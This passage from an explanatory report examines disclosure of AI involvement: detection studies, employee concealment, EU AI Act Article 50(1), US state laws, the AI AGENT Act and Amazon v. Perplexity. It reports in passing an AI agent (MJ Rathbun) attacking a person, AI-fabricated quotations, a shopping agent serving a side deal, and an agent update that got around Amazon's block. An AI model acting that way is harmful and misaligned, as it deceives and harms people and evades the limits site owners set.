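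The share of articles flagged rose from zero in the first month to 11.3% in the last. Over the whole period the detector flagged 195 articles, and only six (3.1%) included a disclosure of AI help with the writing.

Because the detector can make mistakes, 97% is an unreliable estimate of the share of AI-using authors who hid it. Even before AI writing tools became popular, the detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in a month, and most of these were probably false alarms. If the false-alarm rate averaged 1%, about 73 of the 195 flagged articles would be false alarms, and the six disclosures would be 5% of the remaining 122. The detector may also have missed some AI text. It flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed AI help, although the other nine may have contained too little AI text to qualify. The evidence for the upward trend is stronger than the evidence for the disclosure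 rate, since 11.3% is about five times the highest monthly figure from before these tools became popular.

In economics, detectors and disclosures mostly identify different papers. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found that a detector flagged only about one in seven working papers that disclosed AI use, and that only about one in eight flagged papers contained a disclosure. At these rates, if 70 papers disclosed AI use and the detector flagged 80, only ten would be in both groups. Counting only disclosures would miss 70 flagged papers, and counting only flagged papers would miss 60 that disclosed AI use.

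Dishonesty and detector errors do not fully explain this mismatch. An economist who uses AI to clean data leaves no trace in the prose, and light AI editing does not always require disclosure. None of these figures therefore measures the share of authors who broke a disclosure rule. To calculate that share, researchers would need to know what each author did with AI and what the journal required at the time.

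### Employees and delegated dishonesty

Outside publishing, much of the evidence comes from employees' self-reports. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and reported that 57% of employees hid their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own. That figure does not distinguish an employee who once had AI polish an email from one who delegates every report. It also does not show how many of these employees had a duty to disclose their AI use, so the survey is better evidence that hiding AI use is common than that it usually breaks a rule.

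Delegation may also make people less honest, whether or not they hide the delegation. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in *Nature*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Other participants delegated the reporting to an AI system and chose how it should balance accuracy against profit, which let them gain from false reports without explicitly asking for any. Only 12% to 16% of them were honest.

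These experiments tested delegation rather than concealment, so they provide no evidence that disclosure would have made the participants more honest. A die-roll game is also very different from the work of an insurer's complaints department. But if people are more willing to cheat when they delegate to a machine, their supervisors have more reason to want to know when they are doing so.

### How concealment weakens oversight

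Concealment can lead people to check the wrong things. A client who thinks a consultant compiled a list of references may check whether they are relevant, but probably not whether they exist. Medical editors have found that fabricated references can pass a quick inspection because they look plausible and sometimes carry the names of real authors. In the Deloitte case, it took a welfare academic to raise the alarm. On Reddit, readers of a comment by a supposed rape victim had good reason to respond with tact rather than ask for proof.

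Hidden AI use can also lead people to blame the wrong cause for an error. If a person has copied a footnote badly, it makes sense to compare the footnotes with the original notes, but if an AI tool has invented one, someone should check everything else the tool produced. According to Rishniw, Deloitte had told DEWR that the errors were limited to badly transcribed citations and references. Deloitte's later review also found errors in the court case summary, the other text it had put through an AI tool. DEWR could have asked about that summary at once if it had known how Deloitte's staff had used AI.

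Managers who cannot tell which work involved AI will also struggle to judge whether AI is making the work better or worse. Suppose an office produces 100 reports with AI, of which 20 contain serious errors, and 100 without it, of which 5 do. If staff disclose AI use in only 20 of the AI reports, and 4 of those contain errors, the manager sees the correct 20% error rate for disclosed AI work. But the supposedly unaided work now includes the other 80 AI reports, which raises its error rate from 5% to about 12%. The difference appears to be about 8 percentage points instead of 15. If the most careful employees are also the most likely to disclose, AI could even appear to reduce errors.

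The example is invented, and the real cases do not show how often any of these problems occurs, but they do show how concealment can affect a victim. After the attack on Shambaugh, MJ Rathbun stayed active, and for days Shambaugh did not know whom to ask to stop it. Meanwhile, the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. After Shambaugh publicly asked for a correction, the site took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. An AI tool had produced false statements in both cases, but only the article had a publisher whom Shambaugh could hold to account.

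## What the law now requires AI agents to reveal

People who dealt with MJ Rathbun could tell it was software, but not who was running it. In the European Union, an agent is now supposed to reveal both. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly learn that they are dealing with AI. For agents, the European Commission's guidelines of July 20, 2026 extend this requirement to the identity of the principal. American law is patchier. Several states require disclosure in particular settings, a Senate bill would regulate how agents enter large websites, and Amazon is suing Perplexity over a shopping agent that did not identify itself.

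### Which systems Article 50(1) covers

The European Commission lists four conditions, and a system has to meet all of them:

1. It must be an AI system. An ordinary out-of-office email does not qualify.
2. Its provider must intend it to interact with people, so that each side can respond to the other. A single message and reply is enough, and the AI may write first.
3. The interaction must be direct. A system that writes to a customer qualifies, but one that suggests wording to a human employee does not.
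4. The other party must be a natural person, meaning a human being, including one who represents a company.

Agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate or buy things meet these conditions whenever they deal with people. Article 50(1) does not apply if two companies' agents negotiate a price and no person is meant to see the messages. But a provider can't avoid the duty by putting a second agent between its own agent and a person, because the Commission also treats a chain of agents as covered when the last one talks to a person.

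The Act does not cover AI systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI speaker from a human one, which would make little sense if the AI had to disclose what it was. The Zurich experiment on Reddit might have been exempt from Article 50 for the same reason, although research ethics rules would still have applied.

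### The agent and the person it acts for

In paragraph 31 of the guidelines, the European Commission writes that AI agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". If a tenant's agent emails a plumber to arrange a repair, the email should make clear that an AI agent wrote it and name the tenant. MJ Rathbun would have met only the first of these requirements.

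A provider often cannot know in advance whom an agent will meet, since the same product may fill in web forms one day and write to a school secretary the next. In such cases, the Commission wants the provider to build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a human. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued had no documented disclosure by default, so many providers probably had work to do before August.

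Agents should also identify themselves to their own users at key steps, such as when they ask for authorization, report back, or rely on another agent's output. A user who approves a purchase should therefore be able to tell that the price comparison came from a second piece of software, not a person.

The duty to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the duty to reveal the AI. Article 50(1) requires only that people be told they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission bases the duty to name the principal on the need for transparency about who delegated authority and who is accountable for the result. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider whose agent said "I am an AI" but kept its principal secret could reasonably argue that it had complied with the Act. The Commission could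 answer that the Act is meant to let people make informed decisions, and that a plumber, for example, can hardly decide whether to take a job without knowing who is offering it.

### How and when to tell people

Providers may choose how to disclose. The European Commission suggests a label at the top of an email, a sentence at the start of a chat or a spoken statement at the start of a call. A distinctive tone may help people with poor eyesight, but it is not enough by itself. An agent can also present a digital credential that the recipient can check.

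An AI agent must disclose that it is AI to each person no later than their first interaction. If the plumber passes the tenant's email to a colleague and the agent then writes to the colleague, it has to identify itself again. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or the insurer's complaints department. In every setting, the agent must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks or when the conversation suggests they are confused about it.

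Several common practices do not satisfy Article 50(1) by themselves:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, in the documentation or in a web address
- a watermark or other machine-readable mark that people cannot see
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", which could describe a human employee
- a general notice such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

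The FTC rejects influencers' profile-page disclosures and vague tags for similar reasons. Article 50(2) requires invisible marks, which have no close equivalent in advertising. A provider could comply fully with it and still leave the person reading the message uninformed.

### When the AI is obvious

Providers need not disclose what is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. To rely on this exception, a provider must first work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside the target audience, and then consider what an average member of that group would notice in the circumstances. A separate exception covers systems that the law authorizes for investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent.

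The European Commission reads the exception as covering only cases that leave "almost no doubt". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. A help-desk chatbot on a public website does not, because customers may mistake its replies for a person's. The provider cannot rely on the exception if children, elderly people or others who can use the system are less likely to recognize it as AI.

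American endorsement law also does not require disclosure of what the audience already expects. But the FTC must show that an endorsement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, whereas under the AI Act the provider must show that the AI was obvious. The European Commission is also less willing than the FTC to relax the duty to disclose as a practice becomes familiar. In its view, people may know that chatbots and agents exist and still fail to recognize the one writing to them.

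### Messages that a person reviews

Under the third condition, Article 50(1) does not cover a message if a person is really the one communicating with the recipient. An employee may ask an AI system for a draft, check it and send it without telling the customer that AI drafted the message. For services that mix AI and human replies, the European Commission exempts AI outputs only if a person has "properly reviewed and sent" them as the main party to the conversation. It adds that the mere possibility of human review should not be a way around the rule.

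Maria sends the insurer's letters, but nine seconds hardly seems like a proper review, so the letters should probably disclose the AI. This is uncertain because the Commission does not define "properly" for private messages.

It does explain what counts as review under Article 50(4), which has a separate exception. That paragraph requires deployers to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. They can leave out the label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission wants the responsible party's contact details to be public and easy to find. If a hospital puts AI-written diet advice on its website, the advice needs no label once a dietitian has checked the facts and the hospital takes responsibility.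 The exception no longer applies if someone then has AI rewrite the advice.

Article 50(4) does not apply to the insurer's letters, whether or not a person reviews them, because they are private correspondence. It also does not apply to advice on regulatory compliance that a consultant writes with AI for a client. A firm in the EU could therefore do what Deloitte did in Australia without breaching Article 50(4), as long as the report stayed with the client. If the report were published to inform the public, the deployer would have to label it or meet the conditions of the exception. The Act has different rules for letters and articles on whether human review excuses disclosure.

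### Providers, guidelines and fines

Article 50(1) binds providers, not deployers. The software company that sells the insurer its agent must ensure that customers learn they are dealing with an AI for as long as the product is in use, whoever is using it. This applies even if the company is based outside the EU, provided that it sells the agent in the EU or the agent's output is used there. The insurer, which decided to sign the letters "Maria", has no duty under this paragraph unless it is also the provider. EU consumer law may still apply to the insurer, because it prohibits misleading commercial practices whatever technology a company uses.

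According to the European Commission, a business can also become a provider if it modifies someone else's AI system and puts it into service under its own name. Platforms tend to leave disclosure to the businesses that build agents on them. That may therefore be correct when the business builds something new under its own brand. It is harder to defend when the business switches on a finished product, because the vendor is still the provider.

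Providers also get less help with this duty than with others. The EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in June 2026, offers companies a recognized way to show that they are marking and labeling content correctly. It does not cover Article 50(1), so providers of agents have no safe harbor under that provision. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* explains that, for systems that interact with people, companies can decide for themselves which measures are adequate, taking the guidelines into account.

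The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A software company with a turnover of €2 billion could owe up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could owe up to €120,000. Anyone may complain to the national market supervision authority, which can also act on its own initiative. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives August 2 as the date the enforcement powers began, the same day the duty took effect. Providers of existing systems had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks, but they got no extra time to tell people about the AI.

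### State laws in the United States

Congress has not passed a general law requiring AI agents to identify themselves, so American disclosure duties come mainly from the states. State laws differ in what triggers the duty, and the oldest is the hardest to enforce.

| Law | Trigger | Who owes the duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system deals directly with a person, and this is not obvious | Provider | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
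| California bot law (2018) | Someone uses a bot online, intending to mislead a person about its artificial identity and deceive them in a sale or an election | The person using the bot | None of its own; up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law |
| California AI Transparency Act (operative August 2, 2026) | A widely used generative AI system creates images, video or audio | Providers with more than 1 million monthly users | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
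| Washington companion chatbot law (effective January 1, 2027) | A person uses a companion chatbot | Operator of the chatbot | Action under the state's consumer protection law |
| Utah AI disclosure law | A consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI, or a licensed professional uses AI in a high-risk interaction | The business or professional | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Maine chatbot law (2025) | Software used in trade could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human | The business using it | Action under the state's unfair trade practices law; up to $10,000 per intentional violation |
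| New York companion law (2025) | A person uses an AI companion | Operator of the companion | Up to $15,000 per day |
| New York advertising law (2026) | An advertisement contains an AI-generated performer | Whoever produces the advertisement and knows this | $1,000 for a first violation, $5,000 for later ones |

Under California's bot law, the state must show that a person used a bot to communicate online with someone in California and meant to mislead them about its artificial identity. It must also show that the person did this to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Clear disclosure that the account is a bot protects the person using it from liability. The insurer would probably escape liability even without disclosure, because its letters answer complaints rather than sell anything, and it could say that it chose the name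 "Maria" to sound friendly. Stern and Lemmens's fraud theory for guest authors faced a similar problem of proof.

The California rules that took effect in August 2026 apply regardless of intent. They require large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and audio, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool that checks whether their system made a file. The rules do not cover text, so they do not apply to an agent's emails and chat messages.

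Maine's law comes closest to Article 50(1). It applies if a reasonable consumer might be misled, even if the business did not intend to mislead. A customer in Maine who received the insurer's letter could plausibly claim to have thought a person wrote it, although the insurer would reply that a person approved it. Maine places the duty on the business that deals with the consumer, whereas EU law places it on the provider.

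In Utah, an ordinary business doesn't have to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI unless the customer asks. This rule is easy for businesses to follow and lets suspicious customers find out, but it doesn't help a customer who believes Maria is human and so has no reason to ask. Licensed professionals must disclose AI without being asked in some cases, such as when it collects sensitive health information and gives advice that a person might rely on for an important decision.

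The companion laws in Washington and New York require a notice at the start of a conversation and reminders during long ones, but only for chatbots that simulate a continuing personal relationship. They do not cover an agent that answers complaints or buys groceries. New York's advertising law applies the reasoning behind the FTC's rules on invented endorsers to AI-generated performers, but it does not cover an agent's private dealings either.

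None of these state laws requires an agent to name its principal. Someone in Maine who was told only "I am an AI system" would have received the notice the law requires but might still not know whom to hold to a promise.

### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate would tie AI agents more firmly to their principals, although its main aim is to give agents access to websites. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21. The "AI AGENT" in its title stands for Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill is pending before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, a senator will have to reintroduce it.

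Under the bill, a user could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post or change account settings on a large online platform. The agent's provider would first register with the FTC and certify that it meets duties including protecting the user's data, following the user's instructions, avoiding self-dealing and keeping auditable records. The platform would then have to admit the agent on the same terms as the user, through an interface that does not favor the platform's own agents. It could refuse or revoke access for security reasons but would have to report refusals to the FTC. The duty to avoid self-dealing would cover Riedl and Desai's shopping agent, which bought the more expensive item because of a side deal.

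This scheme requires disclosure to the platform. When the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released the draft, it said agents would have to make clear to other websites that they have valid authorization. CyberScoop reported that the draft would also require providers to link each agent to the identity of its human operator. The introduced bill directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to identify or develop ways for platforms to verify an agent's identity, its registration and what the user has allowed it to do. Breaking the bill's requirements would count as violating an FTC rule, and civil penalties could grow with the number of users affected. The FTC could also remove a provider from its register.

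Davis Wright Tremaine points out two gaps in the bill. The bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, so a hotel that accepted an agent's booking might know whom the agent represented and still face a dispute over whether the booking was valid. It also assumes that agents connect to a platform through a separate channel. It does not cover an agent that takes over the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user, as the agent in the Amazon case does.

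### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser then sends the request to Amazon from the user's own computer. Amazon can see which customer's account is in use but cannot readily see whether the customer or the software is shopping, so the hidden fact is the reverse of the one in the MJ Rathbun case.

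Before Perplexity released its AI assistant Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome in the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognize and block Comet. According to Amazon's complaint, as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon set up a technical barrier in August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it. Amazon sued that November. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf.

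The fraud claim rests on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney issued a temporary order in Amazon's favor. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* quotes her finding that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, paused it while it considered the case (Bloomberg, 2026).

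On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person". Perplexity's servers had not communicated directly with Amazon's, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

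The ruling does not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) quotes the judges' statement that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that other claims against Perplexity remain open. Ropes & Gray notes that an agent that runs on its provider's servers and contacts a website from there might be treated differently. The answer to who is acting therefore depended on which computer sent the request, which doesn't matter to a seller who wants to know whether a machine is shopping.

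The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users, which shifts some of the risk to customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the people who use Comet. He finds the choice difficult because if websites can enforce any condition they like, people may unknowingly break a contract each time they send an agent somewhere, but Amazon had made its wishes very clear, and one might expect the law to respect them.

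MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on September 10 the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's renewed request to restore the ban, leaving the August ruling in place. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. The accusation could matter a great deal if Amazon proves it, because the August ruling depended heavily on how those servers worked.

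The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Among other objections, Amazon said that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. A spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon believes should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

The comparison shows why companies that make agents may prefer that their agents not identify themselves. A website can refuse an agent that does, and Amazon has done so whenever it could. Article 50(1) would probably not settle the dispute in Europe either, because an agent that clicks through an online store is interacting with the store's servers, not a person. If the same agent wrote to one of the store's sellers about a delivery, it would have to say that it was AI and, if the Commission's reading is correct, whose order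 it was asking about.

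## When delegation to AI should have to be disclosed

Maine's disclosure duty depends on whether a customer might be misled, Utah's mostly on whether the customer asks, and the EU's on whether software deals with a person directly. Researchers have not settled which AI uses they should disclose in their own papers or whether disclosure should be mandatory, and the International Science Council (2026) still listed both as open questions in a consultation on AI in research. The answers depend on why anyone should have to disclose AI use at all.

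### The case for a duty

The argument for a mandatory duty has five steps:

1. People rely on beliefs about who did a piece of work.
2. Hiding an AI system's role makes some of those beliefs false.
3. The false beliefs cause harm or remove a check on mistakes.
4. People who gain from silence will not speak up voluntarily.
5. Lawmakers can define a duty that people can meet at an acceptable cost.

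Critics can challenge every step, starting with whether people care who did the work as long as it is good. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of professionals who tried an AI tool for development research, one participant asked whether he should also tell people that his secretary had written a letter. The comparison works for many letters, because the recipient only needs to know that the signer meant what the letter says. But some recipients use the name to judge something else. An employer may read a cover letter as a sample of the applicant's own writing, and the insurer's customer takes Maria's signature as a sign that a person looked at the file. A duty to disclose should therefore cover only settings where people rely on the name in this way.

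Another objection is that silence no longer deceives anyone, since everybody knows that AI writes letters. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email from "Alex", such as a friend's thanks or a job application. On a scale where zero was the average rating, participants rated Alex at 0.39 if they knew that Alex had written the email, −0.94 if they knew that AI had written it, and 0.43 if they were told nothing. Those told nothing apparently assumed that Alex was the writer, even though 46% of all participants had used AI for their own messages in the previous two weeks. The experiment dates from November 2024 and used imaginary emails, so readers may be more suspicious now. If they become suspicious enough, silence will stop misleading them and the second step will fail.

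If the insurer's letter is correct, the customer loses little by wrongly thinking that Maria wrote it. But customers can't easily tell which letters are correct, and they may be less likely to challenge one that a person seems to have considered. Suppose that all 400 of the day's letters reject complaints, 20 of them wrongly. If 10% of customers challenge a letter from a person and 25% challenge one from software, disclosure would raise the number of wrong letters challenged from two to five, and the number of correct letters challenged from 38 to 95. These rates are invented, but lawmakers have to weigh the same kind of tradeoff. Three more challenges to wrong letters would justify 57 more fruitless ones if the letters refused cancer treatment, but perhaps not if they rejected claims for lost umbrellas.

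There is good evidence that people who use AI seldom volunteer that they do. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) found that 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would. The most common approach was to disclose only if the client asked. In theory, market pressure could solve this if freelancers who work without AI advertised it and clients became suspicious of everyone else. But clients would have to notice the lack of disclosure, which Zhu and Molnar's participants did not, and they would need a way to check the advertisements.

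Some people who don't disclose their use of AI aren't deliberately hiding it. One freelancer thought it would be weird to discuss with a boss "which software you use to send emails", and clients typically gave only a vague impression of what they would accept. A clear rule might help such people even if nobody enforced it.

Defining the duty to disclose is the hardest step, because "AI use" covers everything from a spellcheck to an agent that runs a complaints department. The burden of the duty depends largely on what triggers it.

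### Four possible triggers

The simplest rule would require disclosure of any AI use. Nobody could evade it by arguing that they had used AI only a little, but almost every document would soon carry a notice. The European Commission warns that too many notices can lead to "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing them.

A narrower rule would cover only substantial use. Resnik and Hosseini (2025) propose one for research that would apply when authors intentionally use AI to make decisions that directly affect the results, or to generate or analyze content, data or images. Its weakness is that authors decide what to report. A participant in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of how to help researchers write disclosure statements, worried that a phrase such as "used to improve grammar" could mask much heavier use.

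Writers may also misjudge what readers want to know. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people about hypothetical texts. Readers thought disclosure was more necessary than writers did. When the writer let AI take the lead, readers thought it even more necessary, but writers thought it less so. A rule that relies on writers' judgment would therefore work badly for some of the texts that readers most want to know about.

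Lawmakers could instead borrow the FTC's material-connection test and require disclosure when the audience would not expect AI involvement and would care about it. This rule directly targets deception and puts the audience's view ahead of the writer's. But as with endorsements, applying it requires finding out what the audience believes, which will change over time.

The remaining option is to require disclosure whenever an AI system deals with a person and nobody has properly reviewed what it sends. A company can apply this rule without a survey, because it can find out whether an employee read the message. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a proper review.

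### Testing the triggers

The table applies the four triggers to seven cases. It assumes that the person who signs or delivers a text has read it, and that the haggling agent works alone. The lawyer's case need not involve AI, but a hidden lawyer could mislead a judge in much the same way as a hidden chatbot, so the table treats the lawyer as an AI system.

| Case | Any AI use | Substantial use | Use the audience would not expect and would care about | Unreviewed contact |
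|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spellchecked letter | Yes | No | No | No |
| Email translated by AI | Yes | Probably | If the exact wording matters | If the sender cannot read the translation |
| Condolence note written by AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Politician's speech drafted by AI | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Lawyer's unnamed help to a self-represented litigant | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the litigant cannot judge the arguments |
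| Disabled person's AI writing aid | Yes | Often | Sometimes | No |
| Agent haggling over a price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The spellchecked letter is enough reason to reject the broadest trigger. The translated email is a harder case, because a sender who does not know the recipient's language cannot check the result. A line such as "translated with AI" is easy to add and lets the recipient attribute an odd phrase to the software rather than the sender. That distinction could matter a great deal when companies settle the terms of a contract, though it matters little when friends arrange a dinner.

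A review-based trigger would not require disclosure of an AI-written condolence note if the sender had read every word and agreed with it, but the bereaved person values the time and thought that a letter seems to represent. One of Zhu and Molnar's participants, reacting to an AI-written thank-you message, expected to feel hurt that the sender had not taken the time. This is a good reason to write the note oneself, but it does little to justify a law, because the state would have to police private letters and a sender who had to add a label might send nothing.

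Audiences know that politicians use speechwriters. A politician who delivers a speech publicly takes responsibility for it and can be questioned about it, so a label disclosing help with the draft would add little. But if a campaign lets an AI agent chat with individual voters, no one has taken responsibility for the agent's words before voters read them, so the agent should identify itself as an AI.

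A judge may make allowances for a litigant who has no lawyer. If a lawyer secretly drafted the papers, the litigant gets those allowances on a false basis. But a lawyer who has to be named may refuse to help, which would leave the litigant worse off. Disclosing that the litigant had professional or AI help, without naming the helper, would correct the judge's belief and be less likely to deter lawyers from helping.

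Disclosure can also reveal something private. Suppose a person whose disability makes typing slow enters a few words and AI expands them into an email. If the person had to disclose this, recipients might guess at the disability. An exemption for disabled people would not solve the problem, because claiming the exemption would reveal the disability. A rule that exempts everyone who reads and approves their own messages avoids this.

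All four triggers apply to the haggling agent, so the remaining question is how much it should reveal. A shopper at a market stall can haggle without giving a name. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* suggests that when users could act anonymously themselves, their agents should be able to show that someone has authorized them without saying who. In its guidelines, the European Commission instead expects agents to name the person they act for. Anonymity seems better while the two sides are only discussing price, and the seller can ask for a name before agreeing to a contract. In either case, the agent should not have to reveal the most its user would pay.

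A seller might refuse to deal with agents that identify themselves as AI. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose requiring platforms to admit agents that meet standards for authorization, security and auditing, while allowing them to refuse others. This would give honest agents a reason to identify themselves.

The best general rule for agents is to require disclosure when an AI communicates with someone and no person reviews what it says. This would cover an agent that haggles on its user's behalf, but not a disabled writer who uses AI to draft messages and checks them before sending. For work that people buy or judge as a particular person's own, such as a consultant's report or a cover letter, disclosure should also depend on what the client or employer would expect, even if the person who signed the work checked it.

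### What would make Maria's signature true

A rule that exempts reviewed work from disclosure gives people a reason to review as little as possible, as some guest authors did with company drafts. One participant in *Learning from AVA* considered disclosure unnecessary because "the human reviewer has already validated and removed those risks", but this is true only if the reviewer looked for those risks.

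For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues, then gave them AI versions to edit until these reflected their opinions. The participants edited the AI text only 23% of the time, and usually slightly. Readers who did not know which version was which thought the AI versions came from more confident, more educated and politically more extreme people. Most participants had said they did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme, yet they approved text that did. In a follow-up experiment, warnings about such effects did not reliably make people edit more.

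However, a lack of edits does not prove a lack of review. Participants preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. They may have read it carefully and agreed with it. Maria could also have good reasons for approving a letter unchanged, so the insurer needs several kinds of evidence of review.

Time is the easiest to measure. If Maria needs one minute to read a letter and four to compare it with the customer's file, she can review 12 letters in an hour, not 400. Reviewing all 400 would take more than 33 hours, or about a day's work for five employees. She can't have done the job if the records show nine seconds per letter, but five minutes per letter wouldn't prove that she did, since she could have left each letter open while doing something else.

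Maria's corrections are better evidence when compared with the number of wrong letters. If 20 letters a day are wrong, a careful reviewer should change or reject roughly that many. If Maria approves every letter unchanged for a month of 20 working days, she has probably missed about 400 wrong letters. The insurer could test her directly by adding letters with known errors to the pile and counting how many she catches.

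Maria also needs the power to refuse. For published text, the European Commission's definition of editorial control includes the authority to alter or reject the substance. Maria might have a "reject" button but lack that authority in practice, because a manager expects 400 approvals an hour or because only the software can reopen a claim. Adding a second AI system to check the first would not help, because the Commission does not count automated review.

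Maria's signature would be honest if she had compared the letter with the file, understood the reasons for the decision and been free to change it. The insurer may not be able to afford this for every letter, but it could have her check the most important ones. If 40 of the 400 letters refuse large claims, Maria can review and sign those in three hours and 20 minutes. The other 360 can go out in the company's name, with a notice that AI wrote them and a telephone number for someone who can reopen the case.

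Even for the 40 letters Maria reviewed, there is a question of how to word the disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* asked researchers about work done mostly by the author, who checks the AI closely, and work done mostly by the AI, with the author checking loosely. Maria's letters fit neither description, because the AI does most of the work and she checks it closely. The most accurate notice would state both facts: "An AI system drafted this letter. Maria checked it against your file."

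### The case for voluntary disclosure

In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should not have to disclose using AI to revise a paper's grammar, style and readability. Some of them had supported mandatory disclosure. They now believe AI is becoming an ordinary part of writing software, and they point out that researchers do not acknowledge their word processors or the post office that carries their samples.

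Hosseini and colleagues also doubt that disclosure would help readers. Readers would need to know which sentences the AI had changed, and how, to decide which ones to treat with caution, and few authors could keep such a record. A general statement that "ChatGPT was used" has little value. It might even do harm, because reviewers could take it as a sign that the author is not a native English speaker and judge the paper more harshly. Hosseini and colleagues would let authors describe their AI use by ticking a box that readers would see only after publication.

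This is a strong case for exempting language editing from disclosure. Even where disclosure is mandatory, hiding it from reviewers is a sensible way to protect authors. The argument that journals cannot enforce a duty to disclose is weaker, because a rule that catches few people at first can still matter when evidence turns up later. Journals could not reliably detect ghostwriters either, but once Monsanto's emails became public, the authorship rules gave an editor grounds to retract the glyphosate review.

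The line between revising and writing is also less clear than Hosseini and colleagues suggest. They think it depends on what the user asks for. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' impressions of a writer shifted even when the AI received the writer's full paragraph and only had to improve or rewrite it. The average shift was about five or six points on a 100-point scale, roughly half as large as when the AI started with only a rating of the writer's opinion. In any case, the proposal concerns papers whose named authors must answer for every sentence, so it gives no reason to excuse an agent that writes to strangers by itself.

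### Limits on compelled speech

In the United States, a duty to disclose also has to survive the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law tells people what to say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
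- The *Central Hudson* test applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It allows the government to require purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures that are reasonably related to its interest and not unduly burdensome.

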